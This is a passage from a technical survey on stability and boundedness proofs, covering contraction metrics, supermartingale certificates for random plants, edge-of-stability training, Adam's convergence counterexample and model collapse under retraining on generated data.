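For controllers that must follow a changing path, a contraction metric is more suitable than a Lyapunov function for one equilibrium. A neural contraction metric is a network that outputs the matrix $M(x)$ from the section on contraction. Training adjusts the network, often together with the controller, until the contraction inequality holds for the plant under that controller. According to Dawson and colleagues, the controller can then follow any path the plant is capable of. Having the network output $C(x)^\top C(x) + 0.1I$ guarantees the positive lower bound on $M$.

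The check takes more computation than for a Lyapunov function because the inequality has to hold for every state, every planned state and every planned input. For the six-dimensional quadrotor with two rotors, that is 14 variables. Boffi and colleagues show that one can also learn a metric without the plant's equations, by simulating pairs of trajectories that start close together and measuring the gap between them.

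### Certificates for random plants

If the plant is random, for instance because of wind, the verifier checks the expected change in $V$, and the guarantee is probabilistic. The simplest certificate of this kind is a ranking supermartingale, a non-negative $V$ whose expected value falls by at least $\varepsilon$ per step outside a target set. The plant then reaches the target with probability one, after at most $V(x_0)/\varepsilon$ steps on average.

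A reach-avoid certificate also covers an unsafe set. It requires four inequalities, with constants $\alpha < \beta$:

- $V \ge 0$ everywhere.
- $V \le \alpha$ at every possible start.
- $V \ge \beta$ in the unsafe set.
- Outside the target, wherever $V \le \beta$, the expected value of $V$ falls by at least some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$ per step.

The plant then reaches the target without entering the unsafe set with probability at least $1 - \alpha/\beta$. Until the plant reaches the target, $V$ is a supermartingale, so by Ville's inequality the probability that $V$ ever reaches $\beta$ is at most $\alpha/\beta$. The plant also can't stay outside both sets forever, because the mean of $V$ would become negative.

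*Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) uses a random walk that starts between 2 and 3, moves by a uniformly random amount between −2 and 1 at each step, and freezes if it passes 100. The target is all points at or below 0, and the unsafe set is all points above 100. The function $V = x + 2$ is at most 5 at the start and at least 102 in the unsafe set, and it falls by 0.5 per step on average. The walk therefore reaches the target safely with probability at least $1 - 5/102$, or about 95%.

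That bound is very loose. The function $V = e^{1.5x}$ shrinks by about 1.5% per step on average, and using it gives a failure probability of at most $e^{4.5-150}$, or about $10^{-63}$.

Neustroev and colleagues extend these certificates to continuous time, replacing the change per step with an expected rate of change. They point out that a certificate for a time-discretized model proves nothing about the continuous plant. Noise can also change whether a plant is stable. For example, solutions of $\dot x = 0.4x$ grow, but adding noise of size $x$ makes a typical path decay at rate 0.1.

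They tested the method on two systems with only two dimensions each, a pendulum with a neural controller and a model from finance. Training needed about 3 verifications for the pendulum, at about 15 seconds each, and about 11 for the finance model, at about 21 seconds each.

Their certificate also contains a stay condition. $V$ must be at least $\beta_S$ on the target's boundary, and inside the target it must fall on average wherever it is above a lower level $\alpha_S$. The paper concludes that, with probability at least $1 - \alpha_S/\beta_S$, the plant remains in the target from some time on. It assumes that the noise vanishes at the equilibrium, but the noise in the pendulum test has constant size. With such noise, the state eventually leaves any bounded region with probability one, as it did in the iteration $0.9x + 0.1w$.

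The inequalities can hold even when the guarantee fails. For $dX = -X\,dt + 0.1\,dW$ and $V = x^2$, the expected rate of change is $-2x^2 + 0.01$. With $\alpha_S = 0.01$ and $\beta_S = 0.1$, the formula gives a 90% probability that the state stays below 0.32 in size forever, which is false. The conditions place no limit on $V$ inside the innermost set, so the state can return there and leave again any number of times, and the 10% risk applies to each excursion rather than to the whole run.

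Many tasks require more than reaching a target and staying there. A robot may have to return to its charger repeatedly or respond to every request. Omega-regular specifications describe such patterns in infinite runs. To check one, an automaton tracks the run's progress, and the certificate is a function of both the plant's state and the automaton's. The new certificate by Henzinger and colleagues proves lower bounds on the probability that a pattern occurs, whereas earlier certificates for this whole class could only prove that it occurs with probability one.

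Such a bound is necessary for the random walk because the walk may freeze above 100, which makes the probability that it visits the points at or below 0 infinitely often slightly less than one. The automated search by Henzinger and colleagues reduces the problem to polynomial inequalities, so it cannot handle neural controllers or the exponential function above.

Value functions reappear here, in a form where discounting helps. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, consider the requirement that if a run visits a set $A$ infinitely often, it also visits a set $B$ infinitely often. In one of their two designs, the policy earns a reward of 1 at each step that it spends in $B$, or in states from which it will never visit either set. Because of discounting, the value $V^\pi$ rises on average as the reward gets closer. The certificate is

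$$W(s) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - V^\pi(s),$$

which is never negative. In $A$ outside $B$, it falls by at least $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{H-1}$ per step on average, where $H$ is the longest expected time from there to the next reward.

The theorem assumes that the policy meets the requirement with probability one, so it resembles a converse theorem. It shows where to look for a certificate, but the result still has to be checked, which may be difficult with a learned value function. At $\gamma = 0.99$, $W$ can be as large as 100, but the guaranteed decrease is only 0.0037 for $H = 100$ and 0.0000004 for $H = 1{,}000$, so small errors in the estimate could hide it. This problem did not arise in the experiments because the Bellman equation was solved directly on a small grid world.

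### When the plant differs from the model

Even a correct proof applies only to the equations given to the verifier. Long and colleagues verify a model that advances in straight-line steps of 0.05 seconds, an approximation that can hide instability. Consider a controller for $\dot x = x + u$ that uses $u = -40.5x$ and holds each action for 0.05 seconds. In the straight-line model, each step multiplies the state by −0.975, so $V = x^2$ is a valid certificate. But the exact multiplier is −1.025, so the real state grows without limit.

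Rounding can also invalidate a proof. The function $V$ of Long and colleagues contains the difference between the value estimates at $x$ and at the equilibrium. If these estimates are near 100, neighbouring numbers in single precision, the usual format for neural networks, are 0.0000076 apart. At a distance of 0.01 from the equilibrium, the term that keeps $V$ positive is only 0.000001, so the computed change in $V$ there may be mostly rounding error. A sound verifier has to round every upper bound up and every lower bound down, because a verifier that uses ordinary arithmetic can accept a function that doesn't decrease.

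Since no model is exact, it makes sense to keep checking the certificate while the plant runs. In a deterministic plant, a single step in which $V$ fails to decrease shows that the certificate is invalid, but in a random plant $V$ sometimes rises even when the certificate is valid. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) solves this with a betting scheme. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money, bets at each step that $V$ will fall by less than the certificate requires, and raises an alarm if its money reaches 20 units. If the certificate is valid, no betting strategy can make the money grow on average, so by Ville's inequality the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

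In their example, a robot moves towards a target in steps of 0.01 and slips back by the same distance with probability 1/4. The certificate is the distance to the target. If the monitor always stakes half its money, a slip multiplies the money by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875, so the average multiplier is exactly 1. If a slope raises the probability of slipping to 3/4, the money typically reaches 20 after about 15 steps.

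Small violations take much longer to detect. In tests on a linear-quadratic controller, with 50 runs per fault, all three versions of the monitor detected a 20% loss of control input every time. With a 5% loss, they raised an alarm in only 12 to 19 of the runs, although the certificate was invalid throughout. Violations limited to part of the state space are easier to detect if the monitor bases its bets on what happened in nearby states. In a simulated building with a 12% loss of heating, the version that does this detected the fault in all 50 runs, after a median of 732 observations, while the two that ignore location never did. No version detected a fault in a tank system when the fault violated the condition on only about 5% of steps.

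An alarm can also occur while the plant is still stable. The robot's certificate requires an average advance of 0.005 per step, so any slope violates it. But as long as the slope adds less than 1/4 to the probability of slipping, the robot still moves forward on average everywhere and reaches the target with probability one. We can prove this using the same distance function with a smaller required decrease.

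## Training neural networks and retraining models on their own output

In supervised training, a network's parameters follow the gradient of a loss on a fixed set of examples, so the loss is the natural candidate for a Lyapunov function. It is one when the step size is small enough. In practice, people train with much larger steps, for which there are accurate predictions but few proofs.

### The descent lemma

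Let $g = \nabla J(x)$, and suppose that the curvature is at most $L$ everywhere on the straight line from $x$ to $x - \eta g$. Applying the smoothness inequality from the section on Lyapunov functions to the loss itself gives the descent lemma:

$$J(x - \eta g) \le J(x) - \eta\Bigl(1 - \frac{\eta L}{2}\Bigr)\|g\|^2.$$

The loss therefore falls at every step if $\eta < 2/L$ and the gradient isn't zero. On a quadratic, gradient descent diverges if $\eta > 2/L$.

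A network's loss usually has no single curvature bound $L$ that holds for all weights. The smallest linear network outputs the product of its two weights, $x$ and $y$, with loss $(xy-1)^2/2$. Every point on the curve $xy = 1$ is a minimum, and the largest curvature there is $x^2 + y^2$, which has no upper limit. But $L$ only has to bound the curvature where the iterates can go. If the loss is smooth and the sublevel set of the starting loss is bounded, the curvature has a maximum on that set. The argument that Cui and colleagues used for perturbed gradient descent then shows that no step can leave the set if the step size is below 2 divided by this maximum. The proof also covers deep networks whose sublevel sets are bounded.

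### Weights that grow while the loss falls

With cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, they often aren't. Take a linear classifier with inputs $x_i$, labels $y_i = \pm1$ and the average of $\log(1 + e^{-y_i w^\top x_i})$ as its loss. The data are separable if some unit vector $v$ satisfies $y_i v^\top x_i \ge \gamma > 0$ for every example. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label of example $i$. One gradient step then raises $v^\top w$ by

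$$\eta\cdot\text{average of } p_i\,y_i v^\top x_i \;\ge\; \eta\gamma\cdot\text{average of } p_i.$$

If the weights stayed bounded, every $p_i$ would stay above some positive constant and $v^\top w$ would grow without limit, which is a contradiction. The weights are therefore unbounded at every fixed step size, and when the step size is small, the loss falls at every step. Similarly, the loss of a deep network with a linear last layer has unbounded sublevel sets, because once the network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up the last layer lowers the loss further.

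Weight decay in the form of a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ repairs this. The original loss is never negative, so the penalized loss $F$ is at least $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$, and along the gradient flow

$$\|w(t)\|^2 \le \frac{2F(w(0))}{\lambda}.$$

For the linear classifier with $\lambda = 0.01$ and zero starting weights, $F$ starts at $\log 2$ and the radius is 11.8. With the single example from earlier sections, the weight settles at 3.36. The bound holds for any smooth, non-negative loss, so it also applies to deep networks.

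For discrete steps, the proof can require a much smaller step size than stability at the minimum does. If the two-weight network is trained with the penalty at $\lambda = 0.01$, starting from $(2, 0)$, where $F = 0.52$, the sublevel set includes a point on $xy = 1$ with $x^2 + y^2 = 104$. The curvature there is about 104, so the proof only covers step sizes up to 0.019. At the penalized minimum the curvature is only 1.98, so a step size of 1 would be stable there.

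### Training at the edge of stability

Real networks show a gap of similar size. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained networks on the full dataset at every step, which removes all randomness, and tracked the largest curvature, or sharpness. When they approximated gradient flow for a VGG image classifier, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. A step size that always satisfies the descent lemma would therefore have to be below 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps, compared with the 329 it took with a step size of 0.16.

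The larger steps work in a way the lemma doesn't predict. In a smaller network trained with $\eta = 0.01$, the sharpness climbed to $2/\eta = 200$. The parameters then began to oscillate along the sharpest direction with growing amplitude, and about 215 steps later the loss spiked. But training didn't diverge. The sharpness stayed at or just above 200, and the loss continued to fluctuate but decreased in the long run.

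Cohen and colleagues found the same pattern in convolutional networks and a small language-model transformer. When they cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 during training, the sharpness rose again to the new threshold. Momentum shifts the threshold on quadratics, and when they trained with momentum, the sharpness rose to the shifted value. This is good evidence that the step size itself limits the sharpness. These results also mean that the loss is not a Lyapunov function at the step sizes people use, so proving boundedness requires another argument.

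### Self-stabilization

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain the pattern with the third-order term of the loss. Let $x$ be the displacement along the sharpest direction and $y$ the amount by which the sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$. A displacement of $x$ adds $\tfrac12x^2$ times the gradient of the sharpness to the gradient of the loss. Descending the loss therefore also lowers the sharpness, and does so more strongly when the swings are large:

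$$x_{k+1} \approx -(1+\eta y_k)\,x_k, \qquad y_{k+1} \approx y_k + \eta\Bigl(\alpha - \frac{\beta x_k^2}{2}\Bigr).$$

Here $\alpha$ measures how fast ordinary training raises the sharpness, and $\beta$ is the squared length of the sharpness gradient. The swings grow while $y$ is positive, and the sharpness starts to fall once $x^2$ exceeds $2\alpha/\beta$.

If we ignore the alternating sign and let time be continuous, the size $X$ of the swings and the excess $Y$ follow $\dot X = XY$ and $\dot Y = \alpha - \beta X^2/2$. Damian and colleagues show that these equations conserve

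$$\frac{\beta X^2}{2\alpha} - \log\frac{\beta X^2}{2\alpha} - 1 + \frac{Y^2}{\alpha}.$$

This quantity goes to infinity when $X$ or $|Y|$ does, so both stay bounded. When $\alpha = \beta = 1$ and the dynamics start at $X = 0.01$, $Y = 0$, the swings never exceed 5 and the excess never exceeds 3.

The proof doesn't hold for discrete steps. Linearizing the two update equations at their equilibrium gives eigenvalues of size $\sqrt{1+2\epsilon^2}$, where $\epsilon = \eta\sqrt\alpha$. This is above 1, so small fluctuations grow, by about 4.5% per cycle of 440 steps when $\epsilon = 0.01$. The paper's main theorem, which compares the equations with true gradient descent, covers only a number of steps proportional to $1/\epsilon$. It also assumes a single unstable direction, and the paper says the result is too local to prove global convergence. In the experiments the fluctuations shrank, so the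 damping must come from terms that the simple equations leave out.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, average out the swings altogether. With $S$ for the sharpness, their central flow at the edge of stability is

$$\dot w = -\eta\Bigl[\nabla J(w) + \tfrac12\sigma^2(t)\,\nabla S(w)\Bigr].$$

The flow uses the variance $\sigma^2$ of the swings that keeps the sharpness $S$ at $2/\eta$. It then follows the part of the gradient that leaves the sharpness unchanged, so the loss never increases along it and is a Lyapunov function again. In experiments with several kinds of network, the flow stayed close to the real parameters. But the derivation is informal, and it takes the limit on sharpness from experiments instead of proving it. Without a proven bound on the distance between the flow and the iterates, a bound on the flow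 guarantees nothing about training.

*The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Berthier, 2026) derives the central flow as a limit for losses with a very steep-sided valley. In a two-parameter example, it traces the missing damping to a cubic term. The derivation matches terms of equal order without bounding the remainder. It also assumes that the iterates converge to a path inside the stable part of the valley, and therefore that they stay bounded. In some artificial examples, both this assumption and the prediction fail.

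### Where there are proofs

Rigorous results exist for much smaller models. Gan (2026), in *Product-Stability*, proves convergence for losses $l(xy)$ of two weights, starting near a minimum whose sharpness is slightly above $2/\eta$. The step size must be small and, at the minimum of $l$,

$$3\,(l''')^2 > l''''\,l''.$$

Binary cross-entropy satisfies this when the target probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. Squared error doesn't, because both sides are zero.

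Under this condition, gradient descent on $l$ alone settles into a two-step cycle when its step size is slightly too large. On $\log\cosh z$ with a step size of 2.1, for example, it ends up alternating between −0.39 and 0.39. In the two-weight model, the product $z = xy$ behaves approximately like gradient descent on $l$ with step size $\eta(x^2+y^2)$, so it too stays in a bounded region. The weights themselves satisfy

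$$x_{k+1}^2 - y_{k+1}^2 = (x_k^2 - y_k^2)\bigl(1 - \eta^2 l'(z_k)^2\bigr),$$

so for small $\eta$ the difference of squares never grows. Since $(x^2+y^2)^2 = (x^2-y^2)^2 + 4z^2$, both weights are bounded. The oscillation also gradually lowers $x^2+y^2$ until the cycle disappears and the weights converge.

Tarmoun, MacDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent*, begin with the loss $e^{-x}y^2$, for which the update is

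$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \eta e^{-x_k}y_k^2, \qquad y_{k+1} = (1 - 2\eta e^{-x_k})\,y_k.$$

With $\eta = 10$ and a start at $(2,\ 0.1)$, $|y|$ grows to 0.59 in four steps and the loss rises 23-fold. By then $x$ has passed $\log\eta \approx 2.30$, so the multiplier of $y$ is below 1 in absolute value, and $y$ then converges to zero while $x$ converges to 2.88.

Here $x$ and $y$ stay bounded from any starting point. If $y_0 = 0$, nothing moves. Otherwise, while $x$ is below $\log\eta$, the size of $y$ grows and $x$ rises by at least $y_0^2$ per step, so $x$ eventually passes $\log\eta$. Let $c$ be the value of $1 - \eta e^{-x}$ at some step after that. Every later step lowers $y^2$ by at least $4c$ times the increase in $x$, so $x$ can rise by at most $y^2/(4c)$ more, where $y$ is the value at the chosen step. After the fifth step of the example, this bound is 0.182, and $x$ actually rises by 0.177.

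Tarmoun and colleagues extend the analysis to logistic and multiclass cross-entropy losses on symmetric, separable data and give explicit bounds on the iterates. These bounds control the swings, but the weights must still grow without limit along the direction that separates the classes.

For logistic regression on non-separable data, *Tight Bounds for Logistic Regression with Large Stepsize Gradient Descent* (2026) cites results by Meng and colleagues that gradient descent may fail to converge above a critical step size. The iterates usually stay bounded even then. If the loss grows at least linearly in every direction, the term that reduces the squared distance to the minimum at each step grows with distance. The term that increases it, $\eta^2\|g\|^2$, is bounded because the logistic loss has a bounded gradient. Far enough from the minimum, each step therefore reduces the distance.

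None of these proofs covers a large network trained on random batches. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) studies that case experimentally. The researchers simulated stochastic gradient descent from saved checkpoints, using step sizes around the one used in training. For most checkpoints from the middle of training, the boundary between bounded and exploding runs was at the step size used in training. They also applied this test to language-model pre-training with AdamW, a variant of Adam. These simulations can't prove boundedness because they are finite.

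### Adam: a published proof and its counterexample

Adam, the most common optimizer for neural networks, keeps a running average $m$ of each parameter's gradient and a running average $v$ of its square, then moves the parameter by $-\eta\,m/\sqrt v$. The settings $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ control how slowly past gradients lose weight in the two averages. Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced Adam in 2014 with a proof of convergence for convex losses. Reddi, Kale and Kumar showed that the proof was wrong in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (2018).

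Their counterexample keeps one parameter in $[-1, 1]$ and repeats three losses: $Cx$, $-x$, $-x$, with $C > 2$. The average slope is positive, so the best point is −1. Take $C = 3$, $\beta_1 = 0$ and $\beta_2 = 1/(1+C^2) = 0.1$. In the long run $v$ cycles through 8.21, 1.72 and 1.07, and the three moves, in units of the step size, are

$$-\frac{3}{\sqrt{8.21}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{1.72}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{1.07}} \approx -1.05 + 0.76 + 0.97 = +0.68.$$

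Adam shrinks the large gradient more than the small ones, so the parameter goes to +1, the worst point.

The original proof needed $\sqrt v/\eta$ never to fall, but here it falls by a factor of about 2.8 in each cycle. AMSGrad, the fix by Reddi and colleagues, divides by the square root of the largest $v$ so far. With this change, the net move becomes −0.35 and the parameter goes to −1. Tran and Le (2019), in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, found that the AMSGrad proof also mistakenly treats settings that may differ as equal, and gave a corrected proof.

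The counterexample concerns only convergence, since the interval keeps the parameter bounded. Removing the interval and using the losses $\tfrac32x^2$, $-\tfrac12x^2$ and $-\tfrac12x^2$, whose average is $x^2/6$, makes it a counterexample to boundedness. At a positive $x$, the gradients are $3x$, $-x$ and $-x$. Adam cancels the factor $x$, so the parameter again moves up by about 0.68 step sizes per cycle. With $\eta = 0.01$ and a start at 1, the parameter is near 6,800 after three million steps. Plain gradient descent with the same step size converges to zero.

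The divergence is only linear because Adam limits its own steps. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

$$\frac{|m|}{\sqrt v} \le \frac{1-\beta_1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_2}\,\sqrt{1-\beta_1^2/\beta_2}},$$

which is about 7.3 for the usual settings of 0.9 and 0.999. The bound needs $\beta_2 > \beta_1^2$. *Asymptotic stability properties and a priori bounds for Adam* (2025) uses the same condition to prove that Adam is asymptotically stable in the paper's sense, and *Uniform a priori bounds and error analysis* (2026) uses it for random batches from a bounded set of data. The example above satisfies it as well, so the condition can't guarantee boundedness on every problem.

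AdamW makes boundedness easy to prove. It shrinks each parameter directly at every step, so $x_{k+1} = (1-\lambda\eta)x_k - \eta\Delta_k$, where $\Delta_k$ is Adam's normalized update. If $|\Delta_k| \le 1$, then

$$|x_{k+1}| - \frac1\lambda \le (1-\lambda\eta)\Bigl(|x_k| - \frac1\lambda\Bigr).$$

A parameter within $1/\lambda$ of zero stays there, and one outside approaches that range if the step sizes have an infinite sum. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, prove this by induction for any normalized update. Like the induction for tabular Q-learning, the proof makes no assumption about the loss or the data. With the worst-case factor of 7.3, the bound becomes $7.3/\lambda$. The bound doesn't guarantee a good solution. In the example with average loss $x^2/6$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, AdamW settles near 2.3 instead of 0.

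For training without weight decay, researchers have mostly bounded quantities other than the parameters. *Convergence of Adam Under Relaxed Assumptions* (2023) proves that, with high probability, the gradients stay bounded until convergence. Like Chandak's proof, this one is based on the first time the bound fails. It allows the loss to have unbounded sublevel sets, so it doesn't bound the parameters. For AdaGrad-Norm, a simpler relative of Adam, *Stability and convergence analysis of AdaGrad for non-convex optimization* (2024) uses a Lyapunov function to bound the expected maximum loss over the whole run.

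Bounded iterates may converge to a point other than the minimizer. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (2026) reports a 2025 theorem by Dereich and colleagues that, for random, strongly convex quadratic problems, Adam converges to the minimizer if and only if the data distribution is symmetric.

### Retraining on generated data

Developers increasingly train models on text or images that earlier models generated. Because each model's output becomes part of the next model's training data, repeated retraining is a dynamical system in which each step is a full training run.

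Bertrand and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, study the case where every generation trains on the same real data plus $r$ times as much data from the latest model. Let $\theta^*$ be the model that fits the real data best, and $\varepsilon$ the distance between its distribution and the real one. The constant $\alpha$ measures how sharply the likelihood peaks at $\theta^*$, and $L$ how quickly its curvature changes with the data. If

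$$r\Bigl(1 + \frac{L\varepsilon}{\alpha}\Bigr) < \frac12,$$

then the Jacobian of the retraining step at $\theta^*$ has norm below 1. Retraining therefore contracts near $\theta^*$, if each run has enough samples to make sampling error negligible.

The condition is stricter than necessary when the model only estimates a mean. The new estimate is then a weighted average of the real mean and the old estimate, so each retraining multiplies the error by $\rho = r/(1+r)$. This factor is below 1 for every $r$, but the theorem requires $r < \tfrac12$ even with a perfect model.

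Sampling error matters more. If a share $\rho$ of the data is generated and the mean of each generated dataset has variance $V$, the estimate's variance around the real mean settles at $V\rho^2/(1-\rho^2)$. This variance is $0.33V$ when half the data are real and $49V$ when 1% are. This may be why *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) calls small, fixed shares of real data insufficient, even though they can keep a simple system bounded.

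A different failure appears when training uses no real data after the first generation. Suppose each generation fits a normal distribution to 100 samples from the previous one, using the unbiased estimate of the variance. The expected next variance equals the present one, so the variance is a non-negative supermartingale, and by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever exceeds 20 times its starting value is at most 5%. But a typical run loses about 1% of its variance per generation. After 1,000 generations, about 0.00004 of the original variance remains, and the model is useless because it produces nearly the same number every time, even though its parameters stay bounded. People call this degradation model collapse.

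### Replacing data or accumulating it

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) uses linear regression to compare discarding old data with keeping it. The source of the paper's bound can be seen in a simplified version where every generation uses the same inputs. Each generation labels these inputs with the latest model's predictions plus fresh noise. Let $e_n$ be the error in the $n$-th model's coefficients, with $e_0 = 0$ for the true coefficients, and let $z_n$ be the error that the fresh noise adds to a fit on the $n$-th dataset alone. The $z_n$ are independent with mean zero, and each contributes $V$ to the expected test error.

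If new data replace the old, then $e_n = e_{n-1} + z_n$. The errors add up like a random walk, and the expected test error is $nV$. *Model Collapse Demystified* (Dohmatob et al., 2024) had already proved this linear growth.

If the data accumulate, the fit is the average over all $n$ datasets:

$$n\,e_n = \sum_{i=1}^n (e_{i-1} + z_i).$$

Subtracting the same equation for $n-1$ gives $n\,e_n = n\,e_{n-1} + z_n$, and therefore

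$$e_n = e_{n-1} + \frac{z_n}{n}, \qquad \text{expected test error} = V\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{1}{i^2} < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,V \approx 1.645\,V.$$

Accumulating data thus has the same effect as the diminishing step sizes $1/n$ in stochastic approximation, whose squares have a finite sum. The amount of data alone doesn't explain the bound. If generation $n$ trains on $n$ datasets all drawn from the latest model, the noise enters as $z_n/\sqrt n$, and the error grows without limit, like $\log n$.

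| Training data for generation $n$ | Test error at $n=10$ | $n=100$ | $n=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dataset from the latest model | $10V$ | $100V$ | $1{,}000V$ |
| $n$ datasets from the latest model | $2.93V$ | $5.19V$ | $7.49V$ |
| All datasets so far | $1.55V$ | $1.63V$ | $1.64V$ |

Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the $\pi^2/6$ Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, argue that the same constant applies well beyond linear regression. Gerstgrasser and colleagues call it collapse only if the error goes to infinity. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) instead uses the term for extra error that synthetic data leave and real data would have avoided, and proves that this collapse persists unless the synthetic share of the data vanishes. Training on accumulated data avoids collapse by the first definition but not the second, because the error stays below $1.645V$ but would have fallen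 to $V/n$ with $n$ real datasets.

The bound also depends on the model. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, maximum-likelihood estimation on accumulated data avoids collapse if the number of samples grows slightly with the number of generations, even as the share of real data goes to zero. The paper also constructs examples that don't meet those assumptions and collapse arbitrarily fast, although the same estimator would converge to the truth on real data.

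The evidence for language models is experimental. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026), a paper on code models, summarizes tests by Shumailov and colleagues on OPT, a family of language models, in which recursive training made rare events disappear unless fresh human data was added periodically. It also describes a study in which models generated logical expressions that a program could check, and the share of synthetic data was the best predictor of collapse. *Preventing Model Collapse* still lists as an open question whether one can prove how much human data is enough.
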